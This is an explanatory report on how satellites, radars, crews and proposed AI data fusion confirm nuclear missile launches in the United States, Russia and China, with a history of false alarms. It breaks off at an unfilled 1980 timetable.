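# Automation and AI data fusion in the confirmation of nuclear missile launches

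## Satellites, radars and the minutes available to confirm a launch

Launch confirmation means establishing that a reported missile launch is real and whether it threatens the country warned. This is the job of an early warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars, computers, communications links and crews that detect missiles in flight and report them. The United States, Russia and China each run one. Its reports go to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Computers have done part of this work for decades, and armed forces now want artificial intelligence to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. All of this must happen within the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and can be about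 10 minutes for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

### How a satellite detects a launch

A rocket engine leaves a plume of very hot gas, and a sensor in orbit can detect the plume's infrared radiation against the cooler Earth. The American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites began this work in 1970. According to AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), each satellite sat about 22,000 miles up in geosynchronous orbit, where it kept pace with the Earth's rotation and always watched the same region. The satellite turned once every ten seconds, and its slightly tilted telescope swept more than 6,000 detector cells across the visible face of the Earth. When a cell passed over an infrared source, it produced a signal proportional to the source's intensity, and the satellite sent the reading to a ground station. Newer satellites add a second sensor. According to CSIS's *Sensors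 and Command and Control*, a think-tank chapter on missile defence, one sensor scans wide territory while the other stares at a chosen area and detects fainter launches, such as those of short-range missiles.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that DSP's infrared sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can produce a similar signal. Motion helps to distinguish rockets from these sources, since a fire stays in place. Exhaust also helps, because the temperature of the gases varies with the fuel and engine design, giving each type of missile a recognisable signature, according to a Reuters report carried by Gulf Times. A harmless space launcher is harder to rule out than a fire because it also produces a plume and climbs. Analysts have to judge it by its launch site, its direction and any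 notice the launching country gave.

The infrared signal from a missile's plume ends when the engine stops, roughly three to four minutes into an intercontinental flight. A missile aimed 10,000 km away must reach about 7.2 km per second, which takes that long at an average acceleration of three to four times gravity. The plume stands out because it is hot. An ideal radiator at 2,000 kelvin emits about 2,000 times as much energy per unit area as one at room temperature, mostly at wavelengths where the Earth emits little. A warhead coasting through space is small and cool, and it radiates at much the same wavelengths as the ground behind it, so a sensor built to find plumes loses it.

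The missile's destination becomes calculable at engine cut-off. On a 10,000 km path, each extra metre per second of final speed carries the warhead about 6 km further, so one more second of thrust near the end of the burn moves the landing point by 200 km or more. Until cut-off, a satellite track gives a direction and a rough range. Once the engine stops, the computers can only extrapolate from the last readings.

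### How a radar picks up the track

A radar station sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it doesn't rely on heat from the target. The echoes give the object's position and, over successive pulses, its path. According to CSIS, the large American early-warning radars are fixed arrays whose faces each cover 120 degrees, with two faces each at Beale in California and Thule in Greenland, and three at Fylingdales in England to cover a full circle.

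The curve of the Earth is the main limit on how far away a ground radar can detect a missile. A missile at the top of an intercontinental arc, about 1,300 km up, is above a radar's horizon only when it is within about 3,800 km, measured along the ground, and a lower missile must be closer. This is why there are radars in Greenland and England, well forward of the cities they help to warn.

These radars work at ultra-high frequency (UHF), which suits searching large volumes of space but leaves them, according to CSIS, with "little ability to discriminate objects". A warhead travels with its spent rocket stage, loose fragments and perhaps decoys, and a UHF radar may not be able to distinguish the warhead from the rest. The same stations also track satellites and debris, so their software has to match every echo against a catalogue of known orbits. Meteor trails, the aurora and the Moon also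 return echoes. Higher-frequency radars can distinguish objects better, but they cover little sky. The American sea-based X-band radar has a viewing arc of 25 degrees, and its crew depends on other sensors to know where to point it.

### The American sensors in late 2026

The United States retired its last two DSP satellites in September 2026, as Albon reported, before their next-generation replacements were in service. That leaves the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which Space Systems Command describes as six geosynchronous satellites and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits that keep them over the far north for long periods. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts ten SBIRS satellites and sensors in total. A CSIS list from about 2017 includes upgraded ground radars at Beale, Thule and Fylingdales, radars then being upgraded at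 Cape Cod and at Clear in Alaska, and the Cobra Dane radar in the Aleutian Islands.

The first launch of Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), the direct successor to SBIRS, slipped from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *first next gen opir missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). RTX (2026), which makes the sensor, announced in April that the first satellite was complete. The launch date is still unclear. The first launches should come within months, according to Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*, but 林 (2026), in *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, relays a report that they could slip as far as 2029. Both accounts are second-hand.

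Polar coverage is also in dispute, which matters because the shortest paths between Russia and the United States cross the Arctic. Albon reported in *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program* (2026) that the Space Force had proposed cancelling its $3.4 billion polar satellite programme. It wants satellites in low and medium orbits to cover the region instead. A House committee restored $415 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

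A handful of satellites in fixed positions make obvious targets, so the Pentagon's Space Development Agency plans to fly at least 300 to 500 small ones in low orbit for tracking and communications, and to replace each after about five years. GAO reports that the lower orbit has drawbacks, because a satellite there can observe a given patch of ground for only about ten minutes before another must take over, and its speed makes it harder to separate a missile from background clutter. GAO also found that the Space Development Agency was overestimating the readiness of some of its technology. Novelly reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* (2026) that the agency resumed launches in July 2026 after delays.

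### The clock

The rough timetable below comes from elementary orbital mechanics and assumes a round Earth without air or rotation, and a missile on the path that needs the least speed. The powered climb adds a minute or two to the times of radar contact and impact, but hardly changes the interval between them. The only published figure used here for first detection is from Gulf Times, where William Alberque of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that American sensors detect a ballistic missile firing anywhere "within seconds". A usable track takes longer because it needs several sightings. Three sweeps of a DSP sensor took 20 to 30 seconds.

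| Event | Intercontinental missile, 10,000 km | Submarine-launched missile, 2,000 to 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite detection | seconds after launch | seconds after launch |
| First radar contact | 10 minutes (radar 3,000 km forward of the target) to 21 minutes (radar at the target) | 2 to 3 minutes (radar at the target) |
| Impact | 32 minutes (28 at 8,000 km, 36 at 12,000 km) | 12 to 15 minutes |
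| Time from radar contact to impact | 22 to 11 minutes | 10 to 12 minutes |
| Left for a leader, if assessment takes 2 minutes and carrying out an order takes 4 | 16 to 5 minutes | 4 to 6 minutes |

The two and four minutes in the last row are only illustrative. A leader gets whatever time the other steps leave. Waiting for a radar takes ten minutes or more against an intercontinental missile and very little against a submarine's, but the submarine case is still tighter because the whole flight is so short. A lower trajectory shortens it further. A missile fired over 2,000 km at an angle of 20 degrees, instead of the 40 degrees that requires the least energy, lands after about 8 minutes, and a radar at the target first detects it less than 6 minutes before impact. On the same assumptions, the leader then has no time left.

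Those minutes are a deadline only for a government that wants the option to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. The argument for this option is that missiles in known silos may not survive a first strike, but the order to fire would rest entirely on sensor data, before any explosion had confirmed the attack. A government that relies on weapons likely to survive, such as those on submarines at sea, can wait to respond.

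### Two kinds of error

A false alarm is a report of a launch or attack that is not happening. A missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to report in time. Every detector has a threshold above which a signal counts as a detection, and raising it reduces false alarms but makes missed attacks more likely.

According to published figures, DSP's six thousand cells sweep the Earth every ten seconds. Even at one reading per cell per sweep, they produce about 52 million readings a day. As a rough illustration, suppose that random noise in those readings follows a bell curve and that a faint plume produces a signal averaging six standard deviations above the normal background.

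| Threshold (standard deviations above background) | False detections from noise | Chance of missing the plume on one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 1,600 a day | 2% |
| 5 | about 15 a day | 16% |
| 6 | one in about 20 days | 50% |

No setting in the table keeps both false detections and missed plumes low. One option is to keep the threshold at four but require a detection in the same place on two successive sweeps. This adds ten seconds but reduces false detections to about one in 20 days, and the chance of missing the plume on those two sweeps is still under 5%. It works because random noise seldom appears twice in the same place. Forest fires and lasting glints do, so repeated sweeps by the same sensor do little to rule them out.

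The standard answer to that weakness is dual phenomenology, which means seeking confirmation from two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radars. Sunlit clouds that fool an infrared satellite return no missile-like radar echo, and an orbiting satellite that confuses a radar has no exhaust plume for an infrared satellite to detect. As the timetable shows, this confirmation has to wait until the missile rises above the radar's horizon.

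Two reliable sensor reports do not settle whether an attack is under way and of what kind. A named commander makes that judgement, which is called attack assessment. Russia's missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 shows how this differs from confirming a launch. The launch was real and the missile was of a type that could carry a nuclear warhead, but the evidence against a nuclear attack came from sources other than the missile's track. Alberque told Reuters that there was no concern about a nuclear attack because nobody had seen warheads moving, other forces preparing or the Russian directorate that controls nuclear weapons taking part.

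### Four tasks and two kinds of human control

Discussions of "automating" confirmation conflate four tasks that carry very different risks. Detection turns raw signals into a report. Correlation determines which reports concern the same event, and data fusion extends it by combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is happening. Validation establishes that the event is real and that the sensors behind the report are working properly, and decision-making determines how to respond to the event.

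A machine can take part in each task under two kinds of supervision. With a human in the loop, the process stops until a person approves the next step. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a person intervenes.

| Task | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A person examines the signal and releases the report | Software issues the report, and a person can withdraw it |
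| Correlating | A person approves each match between reports | Software merges the reports, and a person can separate them |
| Validating | The launch counts as confirmed only when a person confirms it | The launch counts as confirmed unless a person objects in time |
| Deciding | Nothing happens without a leader's order | A response goes ahead unless a leader stops it |

The same label matters much more at the bottom of the table than at the top. If software issues a wrong detection report, people at later stages can still catch the mistake. But if it confirms a launch by default, a crew that has one minute to find a fault but needs two has in effect approved the result.

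Missile warning is already partially automated, meaning that machines detect, sort and correlate data, while people must validate the result before it counts as confirmed. According to the AU Space Primer, DSP's ground computers could generate launch messages automatically or with an operator's help, but a crew evaluated the data and released the messages. GAO explains that an onboard processor on the planned low-orbit satellites will find possible missiles in the images and form tracks before anything reaches the ground. Some notifications go out automatically for short-range weapons that threaten neither the United States nor its allies, but longer-range launches and direct threats require human analysis and decision, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times.

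## What machines and people each do in confirming a launch today

The fullest public account of how the United States confirms a launch is Strategic Command Instruction 534-16 (SI 534-16), a working manual issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. In 2018 the command released a redacted copy of the 111-page manual to the Nautilus Institute, a research group on nuclear security, under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director goes through the text point by point in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. He cautions that Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction and modernised much of the equipment, though he thinks the main design still holds. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) matches the manual's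 outline of the confirmation chain and gives more recent names for several units.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that American NC3, which includes missile warning, has more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems. Within NC3, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) carries a launch report from the sensors to the President.

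### From an infrared signal to an event report

Strategic Command divides early warning into three roles. Detection picks out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise and known satellites. Discrimination identifies which launches could threaten American interests, using features such as the launch site and direction of flight. Notification sends the result to command centres by computer link or voice. Strategic Command acknowledges that crews can adjust the rate of "anomalous" reports in each role but can never bring it to zero.

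Satellites send their infrared data through relay stations overseas to the Mission Control Station at Buckley, Colorado, which fuses the data into event reports. This fusion combines data from satellites of one kind. When two of them view the same plume from different angles, the computers can calculate its position in three dimensions, whereas one satellite gives only a line of sight. Under the 2011 instruction, the part of the system that warns forces overseas gets its top status rating in a region only if two satellites cover the whole region.

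Machines do most of the work up to this point, and a person then decides whether the report is fit to send. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a directive on warning for forces overseas, requires a review of each report's validity before its release on tactical networks. For strategic warning, the 2022 directive makes the Buckley squadron responsible for analysing, characterising and validating the data before they are passed on.

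According to Space Operations Command, the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The squadron's crew can establish that the satellites are working and that the signal behaves like a missile, but confirming an attack also requires the radars, of which the 2022 directive counts seven. A 1980 U.S. Senate report described the same two steps.

Radar crews have at times added their own judgment to the data their stations send. In the 1980s, sensors automatically sent launch data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the operator at a Pave Paws coastal radar also told NORAD how confident he or she was in the report. This gave NORAD the opinion of someone who knew how the radar had been working that day, as well as a computed track.

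### Removing duplicates and matching reports

Each report travels by both a fast everyday route, which would not survive an attack, and a slower, hardened backup. This raises the odds that one copy arrives, but it also means that the correlation centre normally receives the same message twice. Software deletes the slower copy, without an operator, before anything downstream can process it. Strategic Command calls this duplicate message elimination. Mistakes here would be serious because the number of missiles affects how a leader interprets the event. Several hundred missiles could be an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear forces, whereas a single missile makes little sense as one.

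Staff and computers share the job of working out whether a satellite message and a radar message concern the same missile, which is much harder than deleting copies of a message. In 2011, a section called the Missile and Space Domain correlated reports of the event, determined the attack's characteristics and made a recommendation to the NORAD commander. By 2022, the sensor squadrons were reporting to US Space Command's missile warning centres and to the NORAD command centre.

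The staff also need to know which launches were planned in advance, and no sensor supplies that information. Pre-planned American and Canadian launches count as domestic events, as do scheduled foreign launches from American or Canadian test ranges, and the instruction excludes them from the threat category. That category covers any missile that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests and allies anywhere. A launch can therefore count as a "missile threat" even if no one believes the United States itself is under attack.

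If a satellite reports a launch but radar does not detect a missile, there may be no missile, or no working radar may be in position to detect it. Crews therefore rate each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers: green for 75 percent or more, yellow for 25 to 75 percent and red for less. Up to a quarter of the area can be uncovered even when the rating is green, so the absence of a radar track is weaker evidence against an attack than the colour suggests.

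If the data lines or the central computers fail, sensor crews read their data aloud to the warning centre in set formats. Hayes suggests a further human backup, taking the "walkers" in the instruction to be officers who moved between consoles to collect and reconcile information. That reading is doubtful because the 2004 directive lists "Slow Walker" among the types of infrared event the system reports, alongside explosions and fires. Hayes himself also mentions in his notes an early project called Fast Walker, which used satellite data on Soviet bombers.

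### Validation by NORAD and the conference calls

The NORAD commander validates an event, assesses it and warns the American and Canadian governments. He has authority to assess only attacks on North America. Under the 2011 instruction, regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their areas. The head of Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft and takes over from any regional command that cannot perform its role.

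Senior leaders join through a series of conference calls. Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 1985 how the process began. The NORAD Command Director, the senior officer on shift, contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference with NORAD and the bomber and missile headquarters. The director quickly told the conference whether the launch threatened North America. These steps were routine for foreign launches. If doubt remained, the Cold War procedure escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference, which added more senior officers, and then to a Missile Attack Conference, which was meant to include the President. The 2011 instruction has National Event and National Threat conferences instead.

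These calls begin before the assessment is finished. NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that headquarters shares the warning with Canada while its own staff are still working on it. The staff determine in the next phase whether the missile is an attack or something else, such as a research and development shot. He called this judgement important because everything afterwards depends on it. Early sharing gives leaders time to reach a telephone, but it also means that some of them hear about a possible attack before anyone has validated it.

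The same judgement also informs the decision whether to fire interceptors at the missile. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) reports that the President had delegated that decision to US Northern Command. Canadian officers help to assess the missile but take no part in deciding whether to intercept it. Only the President has the authority to order nuclear retaliation.

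The documents support a looser requirement for two kinds of sensor than the condition for retaliation that writers on nuclear policy often describe. In the 2011 instruction, dual phenomenology is a measure of coverage, meaning that the warning system should be able to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared sensors and radar. The 1985 account is closer to a rule, since "no significant action" followed until a second source had verified the satellites' report, but it made an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source. Neither document describes a mechanism that would block a presidential order if radar data had not yet arrived, so the safeguard consists of what officers tell the President and how much weight he gives it.

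One later form of confirmation comes from separate satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The 2011 instruction requires commanders to assess each detonation individually, even if they have already judged earlier events to be an attack. This evidence arrives too late for a government that plans to launch on warning.

### Faster warning for forces overseas

The chain described so far serves strategic warning, which Strategic Command requires to be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Theatre commanders overseas have adopted a different standard, which the military calls "assured" warning, because a short-range missile may land within minutes. The name is misleading, since "assured" refers to how soon a warning arrives. Crews put speed ahead of certainty and accept more false reports.

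The consequences of error explain most of the difference. A false theatre report sends soldiers to shelter for a few minutes, while a late one can get them killed. A false strategic report may reach a president who is considering nuclear retaliation.

Theatre units follow a voice procedure that is almost the reverse of the strategic one, because they raise the alarm before checking it. The first unit to detect a missile opens a "First Detect First Report" conference and announces the launch, the country it came from and the areas at risk. The other units then agree, report something different or say they have nothing to report. The Missile Warning Center decides what is real, may discount invalid information, and gives a summary that includes a worst case. Crews expect some listeners not to answer, especially in a real attack, when they may have more urgent things to do.

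The two systems share equipment, including the Mission Control Station, which sends strategic data over one network and theatre data over another. In 2011, mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan also took data directly from satellites and could feed it into Link 16, the tactical radio network of NATO forces. Hayes notes that a fault in a shared satellite or ground station could affect both kinds of warning at once. He recalls that in the 1980s some experts were reassured by the loose links between regional commands, which would dampen an error made in an outlying command. He now fears that a centralised global system would amplify such an error within minutes.

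He bases that fear on his reading of how the system is organised and gives no case in which it happened. Still, later plans point towards closer links. A U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal 2021 describes work to harmonise the displays for strategic warning, theatre warning and missile defence, and to add data from "non-traditional" sensors outside ITW/AA. The stated purpose was to resolve ambiguity and give leaders more time. With a common display, officers would not have to reconcile contradictory screens in a crisis. But reports made to the looser theatre standard would then appear next to strategic ones, so each report would need to be clearly labelled with the standard it had met.

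### Two presses of a button, and four kinds of error

In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two separate actions to release a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. Strategic Command introduced this rule to prevent inadvertent releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

Two-action release differs from the two-person rule because the same operator can perform both actions. It guards against accidental presses, but an operator convinced by a false signal will press twice. Dropping the second action in a crisis therefore removes little protection against misjudgement, but it makes accidental messages more likely when recipients are most ready to believe them. For some short-range launches, operators may no longer need to press anything to send a message, given the automatic notifications mentioned earlier.

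Strategic Command also defines the errors it expects from theatre units.

| Error | Definition | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A released report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the release criteria | Send a cancellation at once and announce it on the voice conference |
| Mission failure | An event that met the criteria but that no operator released | No corrective step in the definition |
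| Double release | One unit reports one missile under two track numbers | Cancel one message and confirm the valid one by voice |
| Event mistyping | A missile reported in the wrong class, such as a theatre missile in a separate early-warning category | Update the report and reopen the voice conference if new information appears |

The definitions encourage operators to release a doubtful report, because a missed missile counts as "mission failure" whereas a false report calls for a cancellation. That fits a policy of assured warning, but the habit would be dangerous in strategic warning. Strategic Command later broadened its definition of a false report, however. In 2004 a report was false only if it failed the release criteria and also concerned an event that had not occurred, but by 2011 either fault was enough.

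Mistyping a missile may matter most to people outside the theatre, because the class of missile prompts actions at higher levels. A crew that correctly reports a missile in the air can still set off the wrong response by mistyping it. If a fault keeps producing false data, the unit must stop the reports, if necessary by shutting down its dissemination equipment until someone has repaired the fault. People have to recognise the fault before they can do this.

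### Can warning be unambiguous?

Hayes's main criticism is that Strategic Command so often insists that its information must be "unambiguous". He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that a system built on the opposite assumption is "likely often misleading if not delusional". The manual's definitions of false and mistyped reports support his argument, as does its admission that anomalous reports will always occur.

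"Unambiguous" could mean that the report should be clear even when the situation is uncertain, much as an air traffic controller's speech must be. In that sense the word does no harm at Buckley, where crews know the evidence behind a report, but it becomes more dangerous farther from the sensors. A president who is told that the system provides unambiguous warning has no reason to ask which radars were out of service or whether the satellite crew had doubts. The Pave Paws practice of 1985 served a president better, because operators reported their confidence along with the track.

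The volume of events makes the demand harder to meet. Hayes cites one account in which a quiet shift at Buckley involves six to 20 missiles, while recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. He also doubts that a system focused on ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones, which don't fly in a high, predictable arc that radar can follow.

### Russia

Russia also pairs infrared satellites with ground radars, but it has published nothing comparable to SI 534-16. Former Soviet officers have described a sequence much like the American one. The warning then goes to the General Staff and to the Cheget, the briefcase terminal that accompanies the president. The nuclear deterrence principles that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 allow Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are heading for it or its allies.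 They do not specify how many sources make information reliable.

The satellites are the weaker layer. Russia's older satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it launched six replacements, called Tundra, between November 2015 and November 2022. Analysts who track their orbits suspect that some have since failed. Moscow publishes no figures, so the number in service in 2026 is uncertain. Where satellite coverage has lapsed, radar has to provide both the first report and the confirmation. That delays the first alert and means a faulty radar can't be checked against a second type of sensor.

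The radars are in better condition. Russia has ringed its territory with modern Voronezh stations and has been building more, but they are vulnerable to conventional attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged the station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and days later another drone flew towards the one at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. If a radar stops working during a war, Russian officers may not know whether the cause was a local raid or the start of a much larger attack.

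Perimeter, also called the "Dead Hand", is the Russian system most often cited as an example of automated nuclear war. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from other veterans who spoke after the Cold War. They said it entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In their account, senior leaders would activate it in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, including light, radiation and ground shocks, and check whether links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

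On this account a person still makes the final decision. The veterans said Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence how it works today, how far modernisation has automated it or whether the bunker crew still has a choice.

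Perimeter also waits for explosions to confirm an attack, so a false launch report alone should not trigger it. Yarynich argued that this made it a safeguard, because a leader who doubted a warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. His argument depends on the explosion sensors and communications checks working as intended during a war, and outsiders cannot test either.

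### China

China is moving towards a form of launch on warning that the Pentagon calls early warning counterstrike. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) cite the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, which lists infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars that China has for this purpose. Richter and Tom, who write for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, accept that China now has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but conclude that it probably lacks the safeguard itself and that it hopes to control false alarms with data fusion and AI.

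Some of their evidence concerns the value Chinese military writers place on speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response and high alert as essential and barely mentions false alarms. The university later praised a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about false negatives, which in launch detection would be missed attacks. American military analysts did not share that emphasis.

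Chinese engineers study false alarms as a technical problem. One team proposed combining several scans and checking only the target's predicted next position, which resembles the repeated-sweep test described earlier. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy examined sources in space that can cause false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found no comparable discussion of political or procedural safeguards, and infer that the military does not want rules that would slow its response.

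Researchers connected with a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed a system that combines several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with less human work. Other military researchers built models that combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into a single output. Dual phenomenology requires a commander to know that satellite and radar data each support the same conclusion. Richter and Tom argue that a single fused result can hide whether they do, because a strong signal from one sensor may outweigh a weak or missing signal from the other. They expect that operators with only minutes to act may rely on a high-confidence fused result instead of two separate assessments.

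There is strong evidence that China is interested in fusion, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a two-sensor rule, and Richter and Tom say that high confidence is difficult. Engineering journals publish technical solutions and are unlikely to reveal a rule about when to release nuclear weapons, which any country would keep secret. Details of American practice became public largely through disclosure laws that have no close Chinese equivalent. Some of the cited papers also concern "target recognition", which could equally serve missile defence.

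There is also evidence of caution in China. In 2021 an expert writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited American and Soviet false alarms as a reason not to automate retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains an automated retaliation system. Xi Jinping has publicly backed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

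Engineers could merge the data from every sensor into one output, or they could keep a separate assessment for each type of sensor beside the fused one. China may find either design easier to build than the United States would. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* contrasts America's decades-old systems with a simpler Chinese architecture that is incorporating new technology from the start. Richter and Tom list separate assessments among the signs that would change their minds, along with evidence that fused results serve only as advice and more open discussion of false alarms by Chinese leaders. They found few of these signs in the Chinese literature.

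## False alarms on record and what caught them

In the best-documented false alarms, officers found the error by comparing two sources that disagreed, so it matters whether commanders see one merged result or a separate assessment from each type of sensor. Five alarms dominate the debate: a radar echo from the Moon in 1960, simulated data on live screens in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980, sunlight on clouds in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Declassified memos and official reports describe the 1979 and 1980 alarms in detail. Accounts of the 1983 Soviet and 1995 Russian alarms rely mostly on what participants said afterwards, so their details are less certain.

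### How often warnings went beyond the first conference

NORAD counted its warning conferences, and seven years of the figures are public. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, includes them, and Hayes reproduced them in 2026.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
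|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms and explained the levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Duty officers held a routine display conference when a sensor picked up something harmless, or when staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor. They held a non-routine display conference when a detection might threaten North America. The next level up, the threat assessment conference, also began steps to protect the forces. By October 1980 there had never been a missile attack conference, the level that includes the President.

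Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and only six threat assessment conferences. Many of the 999 concerned real missiles on test flights, so they were not all false alarms. Marsh attributes the sixfold rise in these conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise doesn't show that the system was getting worse. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may also reflect a change in NORAD's practice. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably look for a computer fault before calling a threat assessment conference.

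Marsh treats all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of them. Hart and Goldwater's account of the four held in 1979 and 1980 contradicts this. In October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and produced a false report of a launch and its point of impact. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, took a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" before impact.

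In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. One had an unusual computed danger area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The launch led to one of three threat assessment conferences. The other two dealt with the simulated data of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980.

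No comparable current figures are public, according to Hayes.

### The Moon, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes a warning of dozens of missiles and attributes the error to the Moon rising over Norway.

A radar works out distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it places the object a few thousand kilometres away instead of 384,000.

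Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, reports that NORAD went to its highest alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a secret official history from 1975, adds that staff quickly realised the report was false. The alarm's exact duration is unclear. In an often-repeated story, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. If the story is true, judgement about the political situation helped end the alarm. NORAD had no infrared warning satellites in service to check the radar.

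### Simulated data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number at 1,400 missiles. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff were testing new warning software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated launches somehow reached the live displays.

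Output from test software appeared on the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion.

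NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President. Officers also contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline says that NORAD concluded at the same point that an "attack was underway". The headline is probably a mistake, since such a finding should have led to a missile attack conference, and Hart and Goldwater say that none had ever been held.

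The Union of Concerned Scientists is also misleading when it writes elsewhere that leaders "decided against retaliation", because the alarm ended one level below the one that would have brought in the President. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the device that prepared messages for transmission, after the computers that analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screens showed no attack.

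The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The next one escalated much further. The timetable below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown.

| Time on 3 June, from the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
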